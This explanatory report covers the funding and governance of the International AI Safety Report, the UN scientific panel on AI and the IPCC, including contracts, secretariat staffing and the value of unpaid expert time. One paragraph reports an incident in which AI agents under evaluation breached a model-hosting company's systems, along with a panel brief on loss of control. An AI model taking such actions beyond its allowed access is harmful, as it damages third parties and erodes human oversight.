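# How the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI are funded

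## The three bodies and what their work costs

Governments often ask international groups of experts to review the research on a hazard or new technology and report what it has established. Two such groups now cover artificial intelligence (AI). One writes the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which the UK government commissioned after a summit in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel), a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done the same kind of work on climate science since 1988. All three publish their reports for free, so the money and labour behind them must come from sources other than readers.

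### The International AI Safety Report

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where twenty-eight countries signed a declaration and agreed to an international review of the scientific literature on AI risk, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, to chair the review. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024, since updated). The second edition followed in February 2026 and was still the latest in December 2026. Full editions have come about a year apart, with shorter updates in between. One of these, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), dealt with technical safeguards and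 risk management.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits 33 people besides the chair with the writing: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Another 24 researchers served as senior advisers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to an Expert Advisory Panel, which is separate from the UN's Panel and gives only technical feedback. Thirty civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also reviewed the text. The chair has the final say over the text.

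A secretariat is the paid staff who organise an expert body's meetings, drafting, review and publication. The Report's secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, "to provide operational support", according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), published by the Report's Office of the Chair. Some of its staff work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded.

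### The UN's scientific panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which established the Panel and a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. An open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026.

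The Panel must produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. It also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. It covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights, the environment and child safety, which is a much wider scope than the International AI Safety Report's. Bengio and colleagues narrowed that report's second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the Panel's work.

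As of December 2026, the latest publication in the news from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. The brief assesses an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports its finding that stopping this incident gives no assurance of human control over more capable agents. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, which will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

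The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the Panel's secretariat, under Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for technology. The secretariat also includes people from two other UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The secretariat supports the Panel's members but does not direct their scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

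Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the Panel. The Panel's members elected him on 3 March 2026, together with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. As chair of the Report, he holds a commission from one government and decides on scope, writers and wording, whereas on the Panel he shares the chair and is one of 40 members appointed by the General Assembly. The two bodies have separate secretariats, so his role in both does not mean that they share funding.

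### The IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments and works in cycles of roughly five to seven years. In each cycle, three working groups report on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it, and a synthesis report then combines their findings. Special reports on narrower subjects come out between these. The sixth cycle ended with a synthesis report in March 2023, and the seventh is under way. The IPCC selected 721 experts from 90 countries for the main reports of the sixth cycle, and many more scientists contributed passages or reviewed drafts. Government delegates then approved each summary for policymakers line by line, a step that neither AI body has. A small secretariat at WMO's headquarters in Geneva coordinates the work, and a trust fund, which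 holds contributions for a stated purpose, pays for much of it.

People who design AI assessments have had the IPCC in mind from the start. The AI Security Institute described the Report in 2024 as "inspired by" the IPCC, and the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) observes that commentators often compare the Panel to it. In August 2024, a year before the Panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment recommended both broad reports with the political legitimacy of the IPCC, produced over a cycle of several years, and a separate yearly assessment of the risks of advanced AI, led mainly by independent scientists. The present division of labour is close to that, except that the Panel has to report every year. Yearly reporting affects funding because it leaves little time between rounds of drafting, so the staff and experts have to be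 available more or less continuously.

### What the work costs

All three bodies summarise research that others have done. The General Assembly asked the Panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the Report's founding procedures, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), call for up-to-date syntheses of the scientific literature. The IPCC runs no climate models or measuring stations of its own. None of the three therefore needs a laboratory or the large computing budget needed to train and test advanced AI systems. The Report's second edition did use new scenarios and forecasts, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute produced them.

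AISI also runs experiments. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. AISI houses both this work and the Report, but the two are separate, so its total spending is a poor guide to what the Report costs.

What remains falls under four heads: secretariat staff, experts' time, meetings and travel, and editing, translation and publication.

Under the UK government's 2024 procedures, which applied to the first Report, the secretariat handles the administration of recruiting writers, forms the Expert Advisory Panel with the governments concerned, and convenes it. It then collates the members' comments, coordinates the edits, and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policy readers. With more than 30 nominating governments and organisations, and 48 outside organisations reviewing the draft, handling the comments alone is a considerable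 job. The second edition's credits list 14 secretariat staff, nine at AISI and five at Mila, but do not show how many of them worked on the Report full time.

Experts' time is a resource whether or not anybody pays for it, since a professor who drafts a chapter on cyberattacks has less time for research and teaching. The IPCC has hundreds of authors, and their time is probably its largest resource when measured in hours. The General Assembly requires candidates for the Panel to commit to substantial participation in "meeting, drafting and reviewing". The Report spreads the work over more people, but unevenly, since a lead writer works on an edition from outline to publication while a reviewer may comment on a single draft.

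Meetings cost money for venues, flights, hotels and sometimes interpreters. The 2024 procedures call for at least two meetings of the Expert Advisory Panel for each Report. The UN's Panel elected its co-chairs in March 2026 and first met in person in Madrid that April, according to the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so the March meeting was evidently remote. Some members were also due to take part in an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, which the organisers planned as a hybrid meeting that people could join without flying, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Travel costs are the greatest burden for members from poorer countries, whose employers are less likely to pay for a ticket to Geneva or New York, so a body that wants experts from every region has to find funding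 for their travel.

The last stage is editing, translation and publication, where translation makes the largest difference to the cost. The Panel has published the executive summary of its preliminary report in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. The first edition of the Report had an executive summary in Arabic, available on the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Editing takes time as well as money. The Panel issued its September brief as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be ready while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. In the Report's second edition, Bengio and colleagues thank one person for copyediting and another for checking and formatting the citations. That edition is Crown property under an open licence, so anyone may copy and reuse it for free, and the UK can expect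 no sales income to offset these costs.

### The ways of paying

A host government can fund work of this kind from its own budget, covering staff and other expenses as part of ordinary national spending, as the UK does for the Report's secretariat. This is quick to set up because no other country has to agree to it, and that state's ministers and parliament decide whether it continues.

An assessed contribution is a payment that a member state owes an organisation under an agreed scale. The General Assembly sets the UN's scale, based mainly on the size of each country's economy, with reductions for poorer and indebted countries. The payments fund the regular budget, which is the yearly core budget of the UN Secretariat. A state cannot lawfully opt out because it dislikes one item. Many states pay late, but under the UN Charter a state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions may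 lose its vote in the General Assembly. The Panel draws on this money only through the UN's existing staff and services, because the General Assembly asked for support "within existing resources".

Voluntary contributions come from states, foundations or companies that choose to give, often for a stated purpose, and may stop giving. UN officials call spending from these contributions extrabudgetary because it lies outside the regular budget. The IPCC's trust fund depends on voluntary contributions, and resolution 79/325 invites them for the Panel on condition that they are made public.

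In-kind contributions are staff, expert time, venues or services given instead of money. A university makes one when it keeps paying a professor who spends weeks working on an assessment, and a city makes one when it lends a conference hall. The ITU and UNESCO staff in the Panel's secretariat also count if their own agencies still pay them. These contributions seldom appear in the recipient's accounts, so an expert body's published budget can be well below the full cost of its work. The category also overlaps with the others. British officials who staff the Report's secretariat, for example, are national spending for the UK government and an in-kind contribution for the Report's writers.

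## What the UK government pays for

The UK government employs most of the Report's secretariat as civil servants and buys writing, design and translation under contract. Its published contracts come to at least £200,000 for the interim report and first full edition together, and about £783,000 for the second edition. Most of that money went to Mila. These figures exclude the civil servants' pay, which comes out of AISI's budget.

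### How the UK became the host

The UK took on the secretariat on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The summit's chair announced in a statement that day, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), that the UK, as host, would "stand up the Secretariat" for the new report. Other countries were to send representatives to an advisory panel, and the statement contains no request that they pay. The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, so those countries would have no legal claim on the UK if it stopped providing the secretariat.

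The procedures that the UK government issued in February 2024 provided for only two publications, both that year, and left the secretariat to "explore options for delivering reports beyond 2024". The second publication, which became the first full edition, was delayed until 29 January 2025. That day, in the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the department promised to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Bengio would stay as chair for 2025. By April, the science secretary had agreed to extend his appointment by 12 months so that he could deliver the second edition.

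The promise about the secretariat therefore has no end date, unlike the chair's appointment and the contracts. Conservative ministers set up the arrangement, and Labour ministers continued it after taking office in July 2024. They signed the first contract with Mila that August and made the open-ended promise in January.

### From Parliament to the secretariat

Each year the House of Commons votes money to government departments, including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers and officials then divide DSIT's share among its programmes, including the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no separate vote in Parliament. AISI received an initial £100 million from the UK government. It says its funding is £66 million per financial year, with "long-term resourcing commitments" that it does not specify. AISI employs the British half of the Report's secretariat,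 and questions about any edition go to a DSIT email address.

Under this system, ministers can start, enlarge or end the funding without new legislation, provided they stay within the total Parliament has approved. MPs can ask about the funding afterwards. When the first edition came out, for example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises the department, to explain that the UK had commissioned the work and provided the secretariat.

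The credits in each publication show how the secretariat has grown. The interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), credits a "UK Government Secretariat" without naming its members, along with one person at Mila, Benjamin Prud'homme. The first full edition, which the UK government published in January 2025, lists eight people at AISI and two at Mila, Prud'homme and Jonathan Barry. The first of that year's two Key Updates, which the UK government published in October, lists nine people at AISI and five at Mila, where Marc-Antoine Guérard, Claire Latendresse and Cassidy MacNeil had joined. The second edition, published in February 2026, lists the same number at each.

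Almost all the growth took place in Montreal. Turnover was higher in London, where only three of the eight AISI staff who worked on the first edition (Lambrini Das, Freya Hempleman and Hannah Merchant) are also credited in the second. Mila kept both of its original staff, so a good part of the experience from earlier rounds is now outside the UK government.

### The contracts

Four published contracts bear on the Report. The values for Mila exclude value-added tax.

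| Supplier | Dates | Value | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mila | Signed 16 August 2024 | £200,000 | Interim report and first full edition |
| thebigword | 21 August 2024 to 21 February 2025 | £37,880 (estimate) | Translation for AISI, probably including the first edition |
| Mila | 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026 | £720,000 | Second edition |
| Acolad | 18 September 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Up to £62,820 | Translation of the second edition |

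The first contract with Mila briefly describes what the UK government bought as a final report and "an interim publication". The government received one tender. The interim report had come out in May 2024, three months before the two sides signed the contract, so part of the £200,000 may have paid for work Mila had already done.

The purpose of the second contract is much clearer. *International Resource* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's notice announcing the contract, explains that AISI needed an outside organisation to "source, onboard, contract, employ and pay" the people who would produce the Report. It lists technical specialists to write content, graphic designers, language reviewers, proofreaders and copyeditors. UK money therefore paid for writing, through Mila, but the notice does not identify which writers received it or how much each was due.

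Divided evenly among the 33 people whom Bengio and colleagues credit with the writing, £720,000 would come to about £22,000 each for ten months, with nothing left for designers or copyeditors. That is too little to have employed all 33 full time, so probably a few people had substantial contracts, others received small fees or none, and their universities and institutes covered the rest of the cost.

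The second contract was worth more than three and a half times the first, and the notices do not explain the increase. One likely reason is that the team had more to produce. The two Key Updates came out in October and November 2025, during the second contract, and share most of their writers and all of their Mila secretariat staff with the second edition. The first contract may also have covered a smaller part of the work, with Mila or the writers' employers covering more of it.

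Even the second contract does not cover roughly the first four months of planning for the second edition. Bengio and colleagues say the planning phase ran from February to July 2025, when Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German research group, and Sören Mindermann of Mila were advising the chair. The final award notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists the contract's start date as 3 June. It is also unclear whether the £720,000 covered Mila's five secretariat staff, since the description mentions writers and production staff but no administrators. If it did not, Mila paid them from other funds.

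DSIT awarded both Mila contracts without competition. British procurement law normally requires a department to invite rival bids, but allows a direct award when only one supplier can do the work for technical reasons. DSIT relied on that exception both times, and in 2025 also argued that the new contract partly repeated the old one. Its main argument was that the writers had to answer to Bengio as chair, and that employing them through his institute would create "a direct link" between him and them. Officials also cited Mila's standing in AI safety research and its large concentration of deep learning researchers.

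The arrangement is somewhat circular, because a minister appoints the chair and the chair's institute then becomes the only eligible supplier. DSIT did carry out a conflicts assessment. The arrangement also helps the Report's independence, since writers contracted to Mila do not work for the British civil service. But the case for awarding the contract directly to Mila depends on Bengio's position there, which has changed. He was Mila's scientific director when the first edition came out. By February 2026, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, he was its scientific adviser and the scientific director of another organisation, LawZero. DSIT would find it harder to justify a third direct award on the same grounds.

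Translation is the only other item with a price. Acolad, a language services company, won the order for the second edition through a framework agreement, which sets terms in advance for approved suppliers. Contracts Finder (2025), a government database of public contracts, lists the order's value as up to £62,820. The evidence for the first edition is less direct. An order form from August 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Framework Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Call-Off Schedules)*, covers six months of translation for AISI by thebigword, a Leeds company, but does not name the Report. The dates fit well, since the UK government added the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish to its website on 18 February 2025, three days before the order expired. AISI may have had other documents translated under the same order, so the estimate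 of £37,880 is best treated as an upper limit for the first edition.

### The cost of the civil servants

None of these contracts covers AISI staff pay, offices or equipment, or the travel and venues for advisory panel meetings. AISI's summary of its funding has no separate line for the secretariat. Its total funding of £66 million a year is a very loose upper bound on its spending on the Report, since the same money supports AISI's research and its more than 100 technical staff. AISI also mentions more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. The second edition's contracts total £782,820, or 1.2 per cent of one year's budget.

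If all nine AISI staff in the second edition's credits worked on it full time for a year, at £80,000 each in salary, pension and employer's taxes, the team would have cost £720,000, the same as the Mila contract. The UK's total for the edition would then have been about £1.5 million, a little over 2 per cent of AISI's yearly budget. This is a rough estimate. Both the staff time and the cost per person are assumptions, and the first is probably too high, since someone named in the credits may have worked on the Report for only a few weeks. Even if the assumptions are wrong by half, the Report takes up a small share of AISI's budget.

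### What others contribute

Other governments have mostly contributed people and an audience at summits. The Report's publication schedule follows a series of international AI summits, and each host government paid for its own event and included the latest edition in it. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments discussed the interim report. France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted one in New Delhi a year later. A minister from each of these countries wrote or co-signed a foreword. A host's spending on its summit is not funding for the Report, and the forewords do not mention any funding for the Report.

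Governments and organisations that nominate their own staff to the Expert Advisory Panel in effect pay for those members' time. In the UK government's list, updated in July 2025, these members included Canada's chief science adviser, a Kenyan deputy director for information technology and a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. Others came from universities or companies; Japan's nominee was an executive at Sony. Two of the 33 seats, Australia's and the Philippines', were empty at the time.

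Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the nominators for the second edition, although it had an official on the panel for both earlier reports and still had one in July 2025. The contracts and the secretariat continued as before because the UK was paying for them. In a body funded by its members, the departure of the country with the largest AI companies could have caused a budget shortfall.

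### The host's influence over the text

The UK government appoints the chair, staffs the secretariat and pays for the writing, which gives it several ways to influence the report. The civil servants who advise Bengio on recruitment and handle the reviewers' comments could favour certain experts or give some comments more prominence, even without writing any of the text. Writers who hope for more work know that DSIT decides whether there will be another contract. Bengio also has a second tie to the government as a member of AISI's advisory board.

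The main protection is that the chair decides the scope, writers and wording, and the secretariat can only advise him. Bengio wrote in the forewords to both the interim report and the first edition that the UK's agreement to "complete independence" for the scientists was important to him. The UK government says the first edition had "no industry or government influence over the content". Both assurances come from parties to the arrangement, so they are weaker evidence than an outside check would be.

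The advisory panel is the closest thing to a check on British influence over the report. Its members see a near-final draft, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report ends with a section headed "Differing views", so at least one such dispute was published, but neither full edition lists such a section in its contents. The panel cannot block publication or overrule the chair. If British officials had changed a draft to favour their own government's policy, however, nominees from some 30 countries, including China, would have a chance to notice, and several of those governments would have little reason to keep quiet. The UK's own nominee is the chief scientific adviser of DSIT, the department that pays for the report, but that is one seat among more than 30.

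The publication rules also help limit the host's influence. The Report is not allowed to recommend policies, which are what a host would have most reason to shape. Contributors' names must be public, and the procedures call for openness about their interests and the sources they use. The open licence lets anyone copy the published text, so the UK could not withdraw it from circulation. The UK government has closed its own page for the first edition and sends readers to the Report's independent website, where future editions will also appear.

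The rules have weak points. The commitment to an open process is "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues", which leaves the host some room to withhold information. The procedures also applied only to the interim report and the first edition, and were due for review before any further publications. In July 2025, the UK government recorded a new list of panel members on the procedures' web page, but no change to the procedures. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same division of authority for the second edition, so the rules seem to have stayed in use even though they formally covered only the earlier publications.

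The change in scope between the two full editions is the closest thing to a test of the host's influence on the report. The second edition dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as subjects, and kept cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which are AISI's own research interests. The host had renamed its institute from "Safety" to "Security" a year earlier, so a sceptic could attribute the new scope to the host's priorities. Bengio attributes it to an extensive consultation and a wish to complement the UN's Panel. On balance his explanation looks sufficient. The Bletchley Declaration had singled out risks at the frontier of AI from the beginning, and the second edition still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which a security agency would be unlikely to put first. However, an outsider cannot rule out that the host's preferences played some part in the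 consultation.

### The power to stop paying

DSIT could end the present arrangement by letting a contract expire and moving nine officials to other work. The report's editorial safeguards don't protect against this. Bengio, who has final control of the text, has no say in whether DSIT signs another contract, and the advisory panel has no budget to replace the UK's funding.

This worry is reasonable because British policy on AI has changed. The UK declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and a long-awaited AI bill had still not appeared when Onwurah spoke of "an apparent watering down of the UK's previous stance", according to the law firm Wiggin. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes the change as a sharp turn.

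DSIT announced the £720,000 contract for the Report in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit and the renaming of AISI, so its ministers evidently still thought the Report worth having. The low cost probably helps, since cancelling the Report would save little and would break a promise to about 30 governments. It also means that another government or a foundation could afford to take over if the UK left. The staff who know how to run the process would be harder to replace at short notice.

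### The next edition

The UK is the only government with a standing commitment to host the next edition, which it made in January 2025. The commitment covers the secretariat but not the writers' pay, and Bengio's last announced extension as chair was for the second edition only. Mila's contract ended on 31 March 2026. By December, no notice of a successor contract or announcement of a host for a 2027 edition had been found. DSIT published its plans for the second edition in April 2025, about nine months before the launch. For a third edition to appear early in 2027, its writers would need to be at work by now, so either they are working under an arrangement that has gone unnoticed or the edition will come later in the year.

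The January 2025 promise links the choice of a permanent home to talks in several forums, including the UN's Global Digital Compact (a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation) and the network of national AI safety institutes. France's AI minister at the time, Clara Chappaz, wanted the work to continue "in the long term in the general interest", but did not offer to host or pay for it.

The most developed proposals for continuing the UK-led project are in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues published by the Carnegie Endowment. The paper argues that the project achieved a lot quickly, but with a narrow scope, a limited set of stakeholders and a short initial mandate. It proposes that a permanent institution take over the project and include more of the world, and it considers three candidates. The network of AI safety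 institutes would be the natural successor, but its own future was uncertain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has long experience of similar work but a restricted membership. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, has fewer contentious geopolitical ties but weaker funding.

They also considered the UN but advised against giving it both this report and a broader one, because a single organisation might sacrifice the speed, focus and independence that a yearly assessment of advanced AI needs. The UN has since set up its own Panel for the broader task, so if governments accept that argument, this report is less likely to move there.

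Of the remaining options, the OECD offers the clearest way to share the cost, because its member states already pay into a common budget that could cover the Report. It also does relevant work. Opinio Juris notes that it runs the system through which AI companies report on their compliance with a code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of large economies. The political drawback is that China, which helped to launch the Report at Bletchley, is not an OECD member and would have no vote there. The UK's promise avoids this problem for now, because it lets every participating country keep its nominee without being asked to contribute to the cost.

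## The experts who work without pay

The UN does not pay the Panel's 40 members for their work, and the IPCC does not pay its authors. Some of the Report's writers receive fees and many of its country nominees draw government salaries, but it is unclear whether the chair and the senior advisers are paid. The experts do most of the unpaid work on time funded by their employers or research grants, or in their own evenings. By a rough estimate, the Panel members' unpaid time was worth about half a million dollars over the first four months.

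### Pay in the three bodies

The best evidence of paid work on the Report is for its section writers. In its February 2024 *Call for applications*, Mila promised them "compensation and recognition through co-authorship" for one to two weeks of full-time work that March. Each would draft one to ten pages of the interim report and revise them after comments from the countries' nominees. Applicants needed to have nearly finished a PhD and could not work for a commercial company. Mila did not publish the fee. The UK's 2025 contract with Mila also covered pay for writers, so the practice continued into the second edition.

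The lead writers do the most writing, so Mila probably paid some of them too, but no document confirms it. The interim report's lead writer, Daniel Privitera, worked at the KIRA Center, which may have kept paying his salary.

Bengio's pay as chair is also unclear. In December 2025, a member of parliament asked DSIT for the pay and time commitment of everyone its ministers had appointed directly. The reply, available in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), lists Bengio at 26 days a year from 29 January 2025 to 31 March 2026. It gives no pay figure for anyone, including the full-time executive chair of the Office for Life Sciences, so the lack of a figure for Bengio does not mean that he works for free.

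The only terms on record for the senior advisers are in the UK government's 2024 procedures, which promise to publish contributors' names and give them shared credit but do not mention money. Many of the advisers are professors, who probably do this work during time their universities pay for, though they may also receive a small fee.

Many of the country nominees are officials, so their governments pay for their time. Brazil's nominee, whom the UK government lists as a professor at the University of São Paulo, is in a position closer to that of the senior advisers. Companies and civil society groups presumably pay their own staff to comment on drafts, and there is no sign that the UK pays these outside reviewers.

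The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership of the Panel as "a non-remunerated position". The co-chairs are members too, and no document mentions a separate fee for them.

The IPCC says of its authors and reviewers, "These scientists are not paid by the IPCC." Employers pay most authors, at least in part.

### How much time the experts give

Bengio described the Panel's workload to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to the automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), most members had two or three meetings a week. These were a meeting of one of the Panel's seven working groups, a plenary of all 40 members and, for those who had volunteered for a smaller editorial group, that group's weekly meeting. Each working group also had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule and made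 sure drafts circulated. Members also read and drafted outside the meetings, but Bengio gave no figure for the total hours.

IPCC authors commit to years of work. The IPCC chose authors for its sixth report on physical climate science in January 2018, and they worked until governments approved the summary in August 2021. Many were still checking text in 2022, according to a survey answered by 152 of the 234 authors and review editors (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023, *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey*).

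Published estimates of IPCC authors' hours are vague. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, puts the commitment at "hundreds of hours". Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* gives the same figure for the current cycle. Neither breaks it down. Reuters' *‘Hours on a footnote’* describes two authors who had spent hundreds of hours in virtual meetings alone, so the most active authors' total must be higher.

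A better figure comes from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which does for biodiversity what the IPCC does for climate. In *Financial and budgetary arrangements* (2021), IPBES officials estimate that experts give 10 to 20 per cent of their working time, or four to eight hours of a 40-hour week. If the IPCC's physical science authors worked at the same rate from their first meeting in June 2018 until the approval, each would have given roughly 660 to 1,320 hours.

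IPBES has also valued this labour at between $29.4 million and $57.7 million from 2014 to 2020. Its trust fund received $41 million in cash over the same period, so the experts' time may have been worth more than all the money that governments and other donors gave. For one report, the 2019 Global Assessment, Global Issues' *IPBES Shoring up Private Sector Support for Biodiversity Science* (2022) quotes a figure of more than 17 years of free work over three years, equivalent to nearly six people working full time.

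By Tandon's count, the three main reports of the IPCC's sixth cycle had 233, 262 and 228 authors, and the whole cycle had almost 1,000, including those who worked on its three special reports. These counts exclude contributing authors, who supply passages or figures on request. The physical science report had 615 contributing authors, about 480 of whom were not already on its author team.

The work per author has also grown. The physical science team had 165 members for the 2007 report and 233 for the 2021 one, while the literature and the number of review comments grew much faster. Authors must answer every comment in writing, and many told Connors and colleagues that this was a heavy burden. In interviews for *The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle* (Day and Meadows, 2026), authors from all the working groups linked their shortage of time to the difficulty of synthesising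 so much research in teams spread around the world. The Panel's team is smaller but faces the same difficulty, with members in 33 countries and a report due every year.

### A price for the Panel's time

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 17 weeks after its members elected their co-chairs on 3 March. If each of the 40 members worked eight hours a week during that period, the total would be 5,440 hours (40 × 17 × 8), or about three years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, that time would be worth $544,000.

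Only the number of members and the dates are documented. Eight hours is the top of the IPBES range, which seems reasonable for a group with two or three meetings a week and a tight deadline. If each meeting lasted an hour, five or six hours would remain for reading and drafting. The $100 rate is a round number, equal to $180,000 for a 1,800-hour working year, and is meant to cover salary and the employer's other costs. Many professors cost their universities less, while senior researchers at AI companies probably cost a good deal more.

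| Hours per member per week | Total hours | At $50 an hour | At $100 an hour | At $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,720 | $136,000 | $272,000 | $544,000 |
| 8 | 5,440 | $272,000 | $544,000 | $1,088,000 |
| 16 | 10,880 | $544,000 | $1,088,000 | $2,176,000 |

Doubling either the weekly hours or the hourly rate doubles the value. Each extra hour a week per member adds 680 hours in total, or $68,000 at the middle rate. Members surely did not all work the same hours, but this changes the total only if their average differs from eight hours a week. The calculation leaves out February, when the General Assembly appointed the members, and the thematic brief that followed in September. At eight hours a week for a full year, the Panel's time would be worth about $1.7 million.

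### Who bears the cost

Some employers readily accept losing some of an expert's time. Ko Barrett, an IPCC vice-chair who was also a climate adviser at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, told Tandon that she could manage the load alongside her job in quiet years, but that it became "two jobs in itself" around the approval of a report.

Other employers see little benefit in the work. Debra Roberts, who worked in local government in South Africa and co-chaired the IPCC's working group on climate impacts, said that employers in her field often regard IPCC work as a distraction from what they pay people to do. Their staff then do it on top of a full-time job, in the evenings and on weekends, which leaves less time for their families.

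Research grants awarded for other purposes pay for some of the work. The clearest case is the IPCC's chapter scientists, who are usually early-career researchers helping one chapter's authors with references, figures and data. The physical science report had 29 of them. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2022) includes a survey of how the senior authors found the money to employ them. Some used existing grants or the overheads on them, and others asked ministries for more money. At least one arrangement was half paid and half voluntary, and some had no funding. Of the 15 chapter scientists who answered a parallel survey, nine did the job alongside a full-time postdoctoral contract and only one had a full-time contract for the role. One described working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends, between January and March.

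The 15 who replied are only about half of the chapter scientists, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Still, nine said they would recommend the role. Most of the dissatisfied had done work beyond the agreed tasks, which suggests that open-ended demands caused more dissatisfaction than the work itself.

Governments can also withdraw support that experts had relied on. After US scientists lost federal funding for IPCC work, the five Americans helping to write the IPCC's coming report on cities used philanthropic money to attend author meetings in person, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

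### Who can afford to serve

Unpaid service favours people whose employers will give them time for it. In an IPCC survey that Tandon describes, 55 per cent of respondents named lack of time as a barrier to taking part, the most common answer. Some 31 per cent named inadequate financial support from their home country, and the same share had trouble getting computers or research materials. The survey went to 1,520 people who had contributed to the IPCC, and 533 replied. It missed anyone who had never put their name forward because they lacked the time, so it probably understates the barriers.

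The IPCC has nonetheless become much more geographically diverse without paying its authors. Tandon found that the share of authors based in the global south (broadly, the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) rose from 11 per cent in the first assessment to 38 per cent in the sixth. The IPCC achieves this diversity by choosing authors partly for regional balance and helping those from developing countries with travel. The UN also considers geography when it chooses the Panel.

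But a seat does not guarantee an equal part in the work. Africans held 9 per cent of the author and review editor posts on the physical science report but made up only 2 per cent of its contributing authors, whom chapter teams recruit informally. Europeans held 39 per cent of the posts and made up 53 per cent of the contributing authors. Only six of the 29 chapter scientists worked in developing countries. Where nobody balanced the selection, more of the work went to people at better-resourced institutions. Those institutions also have more climate researchers to draw on, so lack of pay cannot explain the whole gap.

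Some authors stop contributing partway through. Roberts saw a drop-off during the sixth cycle among those "most under pressure with the least resources", many of them from the global south. Connors and colleagues heard similar complaints about authors who disappeared midway and left more work for the rest, but could only guess why, because those authors were unlikely to have answered the survey. The pandemic made these problems worse, so a normal cycle might lose fewer people.

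The Panel works mostly online, which saves travel but creates other burdens. When the IPCC switched to virtual meetings, authors from developing countries were significantly less likely than others to see benefits, and some authors complained of calls in the middle of the night. A Panel with members on five continents cannot hold a weekly plenary at an hour that suits everybody, and late calls are harder on a member who has to teach the next morning than on one whose employer has freed up their schedule.

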